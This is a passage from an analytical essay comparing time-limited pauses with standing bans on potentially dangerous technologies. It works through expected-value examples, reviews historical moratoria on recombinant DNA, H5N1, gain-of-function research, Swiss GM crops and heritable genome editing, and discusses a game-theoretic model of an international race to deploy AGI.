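At the original loss of 150, the standing ban is worth slightly less than immediate release because it often keeps a safe technology off the market. Once the loss exceeds about 2,300, even a 5 percent chance of wrongly lifting the ban is too high, and an irrevocable ban becomes the best policy. The standing ban is the best of the four policies only if the possible loss is between about 6 and 23 times the possible gain.

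If the same legislators would vote the same way under either rule, the default matters only when they can't agree. In the illustration, they deadlock 40 percent of the time if the technology is safe and 15 percent of the time if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a deadlock therefore raises the probability that the technology is safe from 70 to about 86 percent. The government should choose a pause if it would want the technology released knowing only that its successors had failed to agree.

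If deadlock were equally likely for safe and dangerous technologies, it would give no evidence of whether a technology was safe, and the pause would be better only for losses below about 233. At that loss, release in period two has an expected value of zero on present beliefs. The limit would be even lower if dangerous technologies caused more deadlock than safe ones, perhaps because the companies selling them fought harder against renewal.

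### How many people have to agree

Economists have studied the same trade-off inside organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, examine how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of individuals, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, any of several units can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also analyse how much consensus a committee should require, given the costs of evaluating projects.

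A legislature whose members can block one another works like a hierarchy under a standing ban and like a polyarchy under a pause. Suppose two houses and a president judge the technology independently, and each is right 80 percent of the time. The table shows the worked example under three rules.

| Rule | Lifts if safe | Lifts if dangerous | Value if the loss is 150 | Value if the loss is 1,000 |
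|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless all three renew it | 99% | 49% | 47 | −77 |
| Majority of the three decides | 90% | 10% | 58 | 32 |
| Stays unless all three repeal it | 51% | 1% | 35 | 33 |

With a loss of 150, a majority vote is better than either a pause or a ban with three vetoes, and it remains better than the ban until the loss reaches about 930. Some of the difference between bans and pauses therefore comes from the number of vetoes. A government could reduce that difference by preventing any single body from deciding the matter by refusing to act.

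Real institutions are less independent than this. The president and the members of the two houses hear the same experts and often belong to the same parties, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the choice among the three rules would make no difference, because each would lift the restriction 80 percent of the time for a safe technology and 20 percent of the time for a dangerous one.

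The first row of the table is a case of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. They consider several people who each want what is best for everyone and whose estimates have no bias. If any one of them can act alone, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile. If each wrongly favours a harmful action with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

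1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which an action has a true value of −1, each person's estimate of that value has a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. One person would go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. The paper's historical cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Others could have done the same, but one person who thought the rabbits would do little harm was enough to introduce them.

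Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Under a standing ban, one house of a legislature that wrongly believes a technology is dangerous can keep it off the market.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act or block alone. In their model, where the action's true value is uncertain and averages zero, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead on any positive estimate. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, an estimate above 1. A majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge. A senator about to block renewal against everyone else's judgement should therefore treat the disagreement as a reason to doubt their own estimate.

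Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support the principle, because dissidents and mavericks have often brought about what people now consider progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action too much for other reasons. Most of the historical cases also involved modest risks, so they offer little guidance on releasing something that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

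### Errors that add up

The same formula applies when one body reviews a restriction many times, so a small chance of error at each review can add up to a large one. If each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly lifting the restriction on a dangerous technology, the chance that this happens at least once in 50 reviews is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

However, the chance of error may fall as evidence accumulates. If it starts at 2 percent and shrinks by a tenth of its value at each review, the total risk is only about 18 percent, even if the reviews never end. The chance will fall only if research continues during the pause and reviewers take it into account.

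A standing ban can also be repealed in any year. If the chance of wrongful repeal were 0.5 percent a year, the total risk over 50 years would be about 22 percent. A pause reviewed every five years, with a 2 percent chance of error each time, would have a total risk of about 18 percent over the same period. A pause may also face less pressure between reviews. Gersen argues that opponents of a short-term law have little reason to put political effort into repealing it when they can wait and oppose its renewal. Congress did, however, repeal the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term. Opponents of a law with a ten-year term will probably treat it at first as though it were permanent.

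However, repeated reviews can weaken the case for a pause. In the next table, the error rates from the earlier comparison apply at every review, and a standing ban is assumed to face a serious repeal attempt as often as the pause comes up for renewal.

| Number of reviews | Safe technology released (pause / ban) | Dangerous technology released (pause / ban) | Pause is better if the loss is below |
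|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% / 50% | 20% / 5% | 622 |
| 2 | 99% / 75% | 36% / 10% | 213 |
| 3 | 99.9% / 88% | 49% / 14% | 84 |
| 5 | Almost 100% / 97% | 67% / 23% | 16 |

If the technology is safe, five attempts at repeal will probably have ended even a standing ban. Wrongly keeping a restriction then only delays the technology, while wrongly lifting one is still final. With five reviews and the original loss of 150, the standing ban is therefore better than the pause, although the pause was clearly better with only one review.

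These limits are too low if delay reduces the technology's benefits. Suppose a safe technology loses 10 of its original gain of 100 with each wait for another review. The limit for five reviews then rises from 16 to about 53, still well below 150. To match the ban at that loss, the pause would need a wrongful-lifting rate of about 9 percent at each review instead of 20 percent. The table's figures also apply only if mistakes are independent from one review to the next. If reviewers kept relying on the same flawed study, repeating the review would add much less risk of wrongful lifting but would also do less to correct wrongful retention.

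### Do set dates lead to better decisions?

A pause may have a lower error rate if a fixed date makes legislators look at the evidence again. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding partly because it would oblige Congress to consider regularly whether the country needed an army. Gersen argues more generally that legislators who decide in stages are more likely to end up with the right policy, because they have at least as much information at the second stage as at the first.

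The benefit of a set end date depends on how doubtful the first decision was. If that decision was probably right, the date adds little information, requires another vote and gives opponents a chance to end a good policy. Gersen suggests that entrenchment may then be the ideal strategy. Legislators may also examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, in which case a pause could begin with a worse decision than a ban would.

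Temporary laws can also limit the effects of panic. People often overestimate new risks, particularly vivid or catastrophic ones, and politicians may have to respond before much is known. Gersen argues that a temporary law lets them act without making a long-term commitment while fear is high. But he notes that people may have underestimated the risk beforehand, in which case the law corrects a mistake. If concern later fades only because nothing has happened recently, legislators could underestimate the risk again at a scheduled review.

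Gersen's third argument concerns companies that know more than legislators do. If a company has to come back for another decision in three years, legislators can punish it then for hiding unfavourable information. Venture capital investors use staged funding in a similar way, keeping the right to abandon a project at set points. With an irreversible technology, the incentive to disclose is weakest when legislators decide whether to allow its release. A company that wins release by concealing a danger may have little to fear from a later review, since the legislature can no longer take the technology back.

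Kysar (2011) disputes the claim that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Some evidence for Kysar's view comes from the late 1970s, when many American states passed laws that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them. The reviews took up much of agencies' and committees' time, and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed in 1982 that they had ended only trivial regulations that would have gone anyway. Gersen replies that those laws were an unusually ambitious attempt to control the bureaucracy and not typical of temporary legislation. Still, an expiry date alone doesn't give legislators research, staff or time, and without these a review may be no more accurate than an ordinary attempt at repeal.

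It is also unclear whether a pause takes legislators more effort overall than a ban. They have to pass it again to keep it, but Gersen expects the first vote to be easier and the law to need less defending before it expires. A legislature that can't agree on a ban might therefore agree on a pause.

Legislators must also decide when to act. Fagan and Khan describe a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that they can't recover the cost of making it, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing, and its short-term benefits are small. With a dangerous technology, the first two conditions may favour delaying a permanent law. The last condition fails if release could happen soon, because the main benefit of a restriction is then immediate. A pause would suit that combination because it provides protection at once and leaves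 the more expensive work of drafting a permanent law until people know more.

### Extra weight for catastrophic losses

The comparison so far gives a loss of 100 the same weight as a gain of 100. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that some losses deserve special treatment and proposes two principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst possible outcomes.

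The first principle supports any restriction that people can still lift, so it doesn't favour a standing ban over a pause. The second can favour the ban. One way to apply it is to multiply *L* by a weight above 1. In the single-review comparison with a loss of 150, the standing ban is better than the pause only if the weight exceeds about 4.1.

A government should be clear about what the extra weight represents. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that calling a loss irreversible may refer to option value, the value of keeping a choice open, or may mean that what people would lose is unique. The comparison already allows the government to wait and decide later, so extra weight for lost flexibility would count the same benefit twice. Uniqueness is a better reason for the extra weight. Losing a species may be worse than losing money of equal estimated value, because nothing can replace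 the species.

Some people go further and recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, applies this rule to AI and argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He accepts it under four conditions, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

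In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein considers the situation where maximin is easiest to defend. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, defends maximin under such uncertainty when people care little about the gains they would give up and the worst outcomes are unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

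Sunstein replies that the argument is almost trivial if precautions require giving up next to nothing, and that people do care about what they would lose when they have to give up a lot. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A society that spent heavily to remove every catastrophe of unknown probability could have nothing left to deal with serious harms that were 90 percent likely.

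But Sunstein also rejects two familiar objections to maximin. Some economists object that it requires infinite risk aversion, which he thinks is irrelevant when nobody knows the probabilities. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty because people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, but they don't actually know the odds. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

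Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds and can usually give at least a range. A range may be enough to choose between a pause and a ban. With the error rates from the single-review comparison and a possible loss of 1,000, the pause is better if the probability of danger is below about 21 percent. A government that could only place this probability between 5 and 15 percent would still know to choose the pause. If its range were 5 to 50 percent, it would have to narrow the range or decide how much weight to give the worst case.

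Strict maximin can't settle the choice between a pause and a standing ban. A later government might wrongly lift either one, so the worst outcome is the same under both. Only an irrevocable ban that nobody broke would rule that outcome out. People who prefer a standing ban because they fear a catastrophe must therefore believe that a ban is less likely than a pause to be wrongly lifted, and that the difference is large enough to justify keeping safe technologies off the market more often.

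## What past time-limited pauses did

The error rates used so far to compare pauses with bans were invented, but a few real pauses show how reviews have gone in practice. In 1974 biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 2005 Swiss voters stopped farmers from growing genetically modified crops. Flu researchers paused some work on the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2012, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" studies, which can make viruses more contagious or deadly. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations proposed a ten-year pause on heritable genome editing, or changes to human DNA that later generations would inherit.

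| Restriction | Stated length | Actual length | What people learned meanwhile | Who decided at the end | Did the decision follow from the learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974 | Until the hazards or the safeguards were clearer | 7 months, or 23 if it ended with the US rules | How to contain the experiments | Scientists, then their main US funder | Partly |
| Swiss crop moratorium, 2005 | 5 years | 21 years so far, now due to end in 2030 | Research found no special environmental risks | Parliament | No |
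| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Which safeguards governments would require | The researchers | Partly |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Until a new US policy | 3 years 2 months | Which studies most needed oversight | US health agencies | Largely |
| Heritable genome editing, proposed in 2025 | 10 years | Not in force | – | – | – |

### Scientists who paused their own work

In July 1974, Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They set no end date, but they called for an international meeting early the next year. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium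 in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it.

About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. After four days the participants concluded, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines. In May a committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued rules for its grant holders in June 1976. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the end of the moratorium to 1976 rather than to the Asilomar meeting.

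The seven-month halt revealed little about how dangerous the experiments were. By its end, the participants had found a way to proceed despite this uncertainty, by requiring stricter containment for experiments that looked riskier. NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, after laboratories had worked under them without apparent harm. Much of the evidence about safety therefore came from limited use. The halt mattered because scientists worked out the precautions before resuming the experiments.

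The H5N1 pause grew out of a dispute over publication. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had produced forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, as Nature reported in *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had advised the government to do so.

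On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Paul Keim, the advisory board's chair, had promoted the idea with them, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. They wanted to give experts from other countries time to discuss how the work could continue safely.

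The 60 days ended in March, but the researchers continued the pause. By October its leaders wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, pointed out that biosafety and biosecurity professionals had by then analysed the work carefully. The Dutch government's advisers still considered the laboratory conditions in Fouchier's original permit appropriate, while Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed a higher level of containment. Both were judging the same kind of research, so they probably differed more because they wanted different levels of caution than because facts were missing.

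The researchers ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they argued that the work's benefits outweighed its risks because a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. They could have made that argument a year earlier. Over that year, government requirements for laboratories had changed more than knowledge of the viruses had. The researchers also asked colleagues not to restart in countries that hadn't yet settled their rules, including the United States, so the end of the pause varied by country.

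In both cases, many of the people who decided to resume the experiments also wanted to do them. They understood the work better than most outsiders could, but a longer wait would have set them back more than anyone else, while the public would have shared the harm from an accident.

### A pause that ended when new rules were ready

The US funding pause began on 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu, as Steenhuysen (2017) reported in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*. It applied to gain-of-function studies of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 21 publicly funded projects had to stop.

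The gain-of-function pause was a conditional ban because it would end when a condition was met rather than on a set date. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation quotes NIH's statement that the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new government policy. Only the government could meet that condition, as with the act of Congress that would end Senator Sanders's proposed AI moratorium, so the pause could have lasted indefinitely. It may have ended partly because somebody was responsible for meeting the condition. The biosecurity advisory board led the review, and NIH paid for a separate assessment of the risks and benefits. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need additional oversight.

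On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for deciding which studies to fund, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) came out the same day. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), the framework required independent experts to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of the riskiest proposals before the department considered them. Of the four restrictions that took effect, the gain-of-function pause comes closest to the theory, because the government stopped funding the work, paid for research into the risks, and used the findings to separate the studies that needed scrutiny from those that didn't.

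CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* noted that some of the experts involved said the 2017 framework left important questions open, such as how journals should report the results responsibly. The pause covered only federal money, so it couldn't stop a laboratory with other funding. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written another policy. The government could therefore reverse its 2017 decision for future grants, but it couldn't take back any results that scientists had published in the meantime.

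### The Swiss moratorium

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. gentechfrei.ch (2025), a campaign group that supports the moratorium, reports that 55.67 percent voted in favour, with a majority in every canton. The moratorium was part of the constitution and ran until 27 November 2010. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a dispatch to Parliament, it exempted research, including field trials, so that scientists could study the crops before it expired. The government also set up a national research programme, NFP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing genetically modified plants.

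This was a good design for learning by waiting, with a fixed term, open research and small trials. Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times:

- In March 2010, to November 2013. The government had asked for three more years so that NFP 59 could finish "without political pressure", as the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* put it.
- In March 2013, to November 2017. The stated reasons were public opposition to the crops and the value to Swiss farming of a reputation for producing food without them.
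- In June 2017, to December 2021, for the same reasons.
- In March 2022, to December 2025. The government wanted time to decide how to regulate plants made with newer genome-editing techniques such as CRISPR.
- In June 2025, to December 2030, because the law on those newer plants was late. The date comes from SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the government's expert committee on biosafety.

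The theory supports the first extension because a research programme was under way, with results due in 2012. The results showed no environmental risks specific to genetically modified crops, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020) acknowledges, but Parliament extended the moratorium again. The reasons it gave in 2013 and 2017 had little to do with environmental risk, so research on that risk was unlikely to change the decision and had little quasi-option value.

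The extensions were not necessarily a mistake, since a country can reasonably keep a ban because most of its people want one. But public support is a reason for a standing ban, not for another few years of waiting. Several scientific organisations seem to have recognised this difference when the government consulted the public in 2020 and 2021. They took no explicit position on the extension, observing that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. Of the 116 respondents who expressed a view, 80 percent supported extending the moratorium and 11 percent opposed it. All 25 cantons that replied were in favour. The expert committee on biosafety opposed the extension, and the government's ethics committee for biotechnology supported it.

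Parliament also made the moratorium harder to end. In 2017 it rejected the government's plan for special growing zones and for rules to keep modified crops apart from ordinary ones, and it removed the government's duty to write such rules. By 2020 the government described the law on growing modified crops as rudimentary and full of gaps. If the moratorium had lapsed, farmers could have applied to grow the crops before anyone had agreed how to keep them separate, so even legislators who weren't worried about the crops themselves had a reason to vote for an extension.

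When Parliament voted for the fourth extension, it told the government to draft a law by mid-2024 for certain plants made with newer genetic engineering techniques. The government postponed the bill to mid-2025 and then to early 2026, partly to see what the European Union would do. In *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), the science and education committee of the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, proposed extending the moratorium by two years. The government asked for five years, and the chamber approved that by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*.

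The committee skipped the usual public consultation, partly because it already knew everyone's position and didn't expect to learn anything new. The deadline forced a vote, but it didn't lead to the fresh look at the evidence that supporters of expiry dates hope for.

The European Parliament adopted the EU's rules for plants made with new genomic techniques on 17 June 2026 (naturalsciences.ch, *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*). On the same day, the Swiss industry association scienceindustries was still urging its government to revise the Swiss bill (*New breeding methods*, 2026). That bill would cover only plants without genes from other species, so the moratorium would remain for older kinds of modified crop. The University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* argues that the moratorium itself needs rethinking, given the growing evidence that modified plants are no riskier than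 conventionally bred ones.

The moratorium has probably been easier to extend because its visible cost is low. The committee reported in 2024 that the moratorium had had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, and companies may still import authorised genetically modified food and animal feed. But economic statistics would not include what farmers might have earned by growing modified crops.

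### A proposal for ten years

In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who was later imprisoned, announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. In 2019 a group of scientists proposed a global moratorium on such births and suggested that five years might be suitable. In May 2025 three industry and scientific bodies called for a ten-year moratorium in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Their proposal has no legal force but is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

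The International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gives three reasons for the ten-year moratorium on heritable editing: too little evidence of safety, few patients who would need the technique, and no worldwide ethical agreement. Ten years of laboratory work could do much to answer the safety question and could also show that other therapies make heritable editing even less necessary. But no experiment can produce ethical agreement, and ten years of debate might not either. If the sponsors would oppose heritable editing without such agreement, even excellent safety results would not lead them to support ending the moratorium in 2035.

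The sponsors repeated their call in November 2025 in response to reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years" and asked for a moratorium until robust ethical, legal and governance frameworks exist. The proposed pause began with a fixed term but now has a minimum length and a separate condition, much like the pause in the 2023 letter on AI.

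The United States already has a restriction with a much shorter term. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in a yearly spending law to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing. The clause would lapse if Congress left it out, but Congress has kept renewing it.

### Why pauses ended or continued

None of the four restrictions ended just because a date arrived, the way the American ban on assault weapons did in 2004. The flu researchers continued their pause past its deadline, and the Swiss Parliament has extended its deadline five times. A majority in Switzerland wanted the restriction at every vote, so it never lapsed by default.

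The three research halts ended when scientists or officials had agreed on rules for resuming work. The Swiss moratorium continued partly because Parliament refused to pass such rules. In these cases, progress on the rules was a better guide to when a pause would end than its stated length. The cases also suggest that a pause often produces mainly precautions rather than discoveries about how dangerous the technology is.

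Precautions can justify waiting even if nobody learns anything about the danger. If rules written during the pause cut the loss from a bad outcome in the worked example from 150 to 50, waiting would be worth (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 50) = 55, compared with 35 for releasing now. Any cut of more than about 33 would make waiting better. This assumes that the rules would come too late to help if the technology were already in use. If they worked just as well after release, releasing now and adding them later would be worth 65. Waiting for precautions therefore makes most sense when an early accident could not be undone.

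The Swiss moratorium is the only one of the four that looks close to permanent. Parliament has debated and voted on every extension, and it could let the moratorium lapse in 2030 or repeal it sooner with an ordinary law. The option to grow the crops therefore still exists, but whether Switzerland uses it now depends less on what is learned about the crops' risks. A government could detect this kind of change by listing at the start which findings would lead it to lift a restriction, then comparing its later reasons for extending the restriction with that list.

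### Why these cases cannot give error rates

These cases can't show how often reviewers wrongly lift or wrongly keep a restriction, because nobody can say with confidence which of the decisions were wrong. Recombinant DNA has caused no known disaster in half a century. If it was safe enough all along, the decision to end that halt is no evidence of how often reviewers would release something dangerous. The H5N1 research has not caused a pandemic so far, but that would be the most likely result even if the risk had been too high to accept. Whether Switzerland has wrongly kept its moratorium depends on how much weight its people's preferences deserve.

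Four cases would be too few to estimate how often reviewers wrongly lift restrictions, even if we knew which technologies were dangerous. If reviewers had correctly kept the restrictions on four out of four dangerous technologies, that record would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 53 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The illustration comparing a pause with a standing ban used wrongful-lifting rates of 20 percent for the pause and 5 percent for the ban. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 75 pauses and 75 bans, all on technologies that really were dangerous.

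The four cases are also not independent. The flu researchers' pause and the later funding pause both arose partly from the dispute over two H5N1 studies, and the same advisory board played a central part in both.

The way people choose cases adds a bias that more examples chosen the same way would not remove. Suppose that out of 100 pauses, 90 lapse on time and 10 turn into long restrictions. If writers remember half of the long restrictions but only one in 30 of the lapses, five of the eight pauses they know of will have become long restrictions, although only a tenth of all pauses did. For research halts, the bias could also run the other way. Grady wrote in 2012 that suspensions of biomedical research were "almost unheard of" and could name only one earlier American example, the famous halt on recombinant DNA. The yearly spending clause on heritable editing is much less famous, and anyone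 who overlooks it will undercount renewals.

A better estimate would need a complete list, such as every restriction with an expiry date that a legislature passed over several decades, and a record of how each one ended. That would show how often pauses lapse, how often legislators extend them and for how long. Identifying which of those decisions were errors would still require judging how dangerous each technology was.

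## Rivals who will not wait

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that if a government holds a technology back, nobody else will release it. If a rival could release it first, the option to wait may be worth very little.

In the worked example, suppose a rival has a probability *q* of releasing the technology while the government waits. Whoever releases it first keeps all the gains, but a dangerous technology costs both countries 150. Coming second is therefore worth −0.3 × 150 = −45, and waiting is worth

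70(1 − *q*) − 45*q* = 70 − 115*q*

Releasing now is worth 35, so waiting is better only if *q* is below about 30 percent. If both countries would receive the full period-two gains no matter which went first, the limit would be about 78 percent.

A larger possible loss makes waiting more attractive, but only if the rival might wait too. With a loss of 500, the limit rises from 30 to 64 percent. If the rival is certain to go ahead, going first beats coming second by 80 however large the loss is, because both countries face that loss either way.

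### How competition erodes the option

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If adopting first is more profitable, each firm wants to move just before the other. This pushes the first adoption earlier, until leading is worth no more than following. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait until the late date that maximizes their combined profit.

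*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000 working paper; published in a journal in 2002) added uncertainty to this kind of race. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent, whose value changes randomly. At an interest rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, a firm with no rival should wait until its project is worth twice its cost, the same multiple as in Pindyck's pollution example. If a rival is already at work and its research succeeds at a rate of 20 percent a year, the multiple falls to about 1.33. If the rival is extremely fast, the firm invests as soon as it expects to break even, so its option to wait is worth nothing.

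Competition can also lengthen the wait. A firm that starts research makes its rival's option less valuable, so the rival responds sooner. Each firm may therefore wait longer than it would without a rival, for fear of starting a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish. This outcome is more likely when the patent's value is very uncertain and when starting first gives only a small advantage. Two cooperating firms would do better still by starting one project and keeping the other in reserve.

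### When a catastrophe would strike both sides

A firm in this patent race can lose no more than it spends on research. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which one competitor's failure would ruin both. Two countries are trying to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and yields a prize worth *V*, of which the other country gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, each country suffers a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are:

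- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The race ends when leading becomes worth as much as following. The expected loss, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. The prize at which a country deploys is then

*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

A country that compared deployment with nobody deploying would require a larger prize:

*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]

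Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A country in this region deploys AGI even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first. A larger *D* widens the region because it raises only the second value.

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing and that AGI becomes safer with time spent on research. Suppose the prize is 50, deployment costs 10, and the risk of catastrophe starts at 100 percent and falls by just under 10 percent of its value each year. The table shows when the race would end and when deploying would first be better than never deploying.

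| Loss to each country in a catastrophe | Race ends in deployment | Leader can expect to gain | The two countries together can expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 150 | Year 2 | Year 16 | Year 22 |
| 1,000 | Year 2 | Year 33 | Year 39 |

In the second row, a country deploys AGI in year 2 with an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. It expects to lose 120, no more than it would lose as the follower.

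The danger can speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Going first then seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and this apparent benefit grows with the loss *D*. If *D* is 150 and the perceived safety advantage is 10 percentage points, the benefit is worth 15, which exceeds the deployment cost of 10. A country would then go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

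### Making the leader pay or share

One of Tan's remedies is to make the leader alone liable for an extra sum if its AGI proves unsafe. When the follower gets nothing, a liability of *D* stops either country from deploying at an expected loss to itself. A liability of 2*D* makes the leader count the other country's losses too. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

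Nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction, so the leader would have to deposit the money beforehand. It would lose the deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because that loss would be certain, the deposit would need to be only 2(1 − *π*)*D*, which at a 30 percent risk is 0.6*D* instead of 2*D*. This could work for companies under a strong regulator, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China pay.

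The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that redistributes profits from AGI. In the example with a loss of 150, a 20 percent share for the follower would delay deployment only from year 2 to year 4, and a 30 percent share would delay it to year 7. A share of about 39 percent would delay it to year 22, when the two countries together can first expect to gain. Above 40 percent, each country would rather follow than lead even if AGI were certain to be safe, because the leader's extra share would be worth less than the cost of deployment.

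The assumption that the loser gets nothing therefore matters less than it seems, since giving the loser a small share would barely slow the race. But if the loser could soon build a similar system, its share might approach half, and the pressure to deploy first would largely disappear. Since the leading AI developers are so close together, this could happen unless the winner used its advantage to stop the others. Losing could also be worse than getting nothing if the winner used AGI to dominate the loser.

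### Would the rival really go ahead?

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, in which a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But the same formula gives both the prize that would justify a first strike and the prize that would make deploying AGI worthwhile when the follower gets nothing. The conclusions differ because Tan compares a nuclear strike with continued peace, but compares deploying AGI with letting the rival deploy it. A country that expected its rival to keep waiting would take *D* fully into account.

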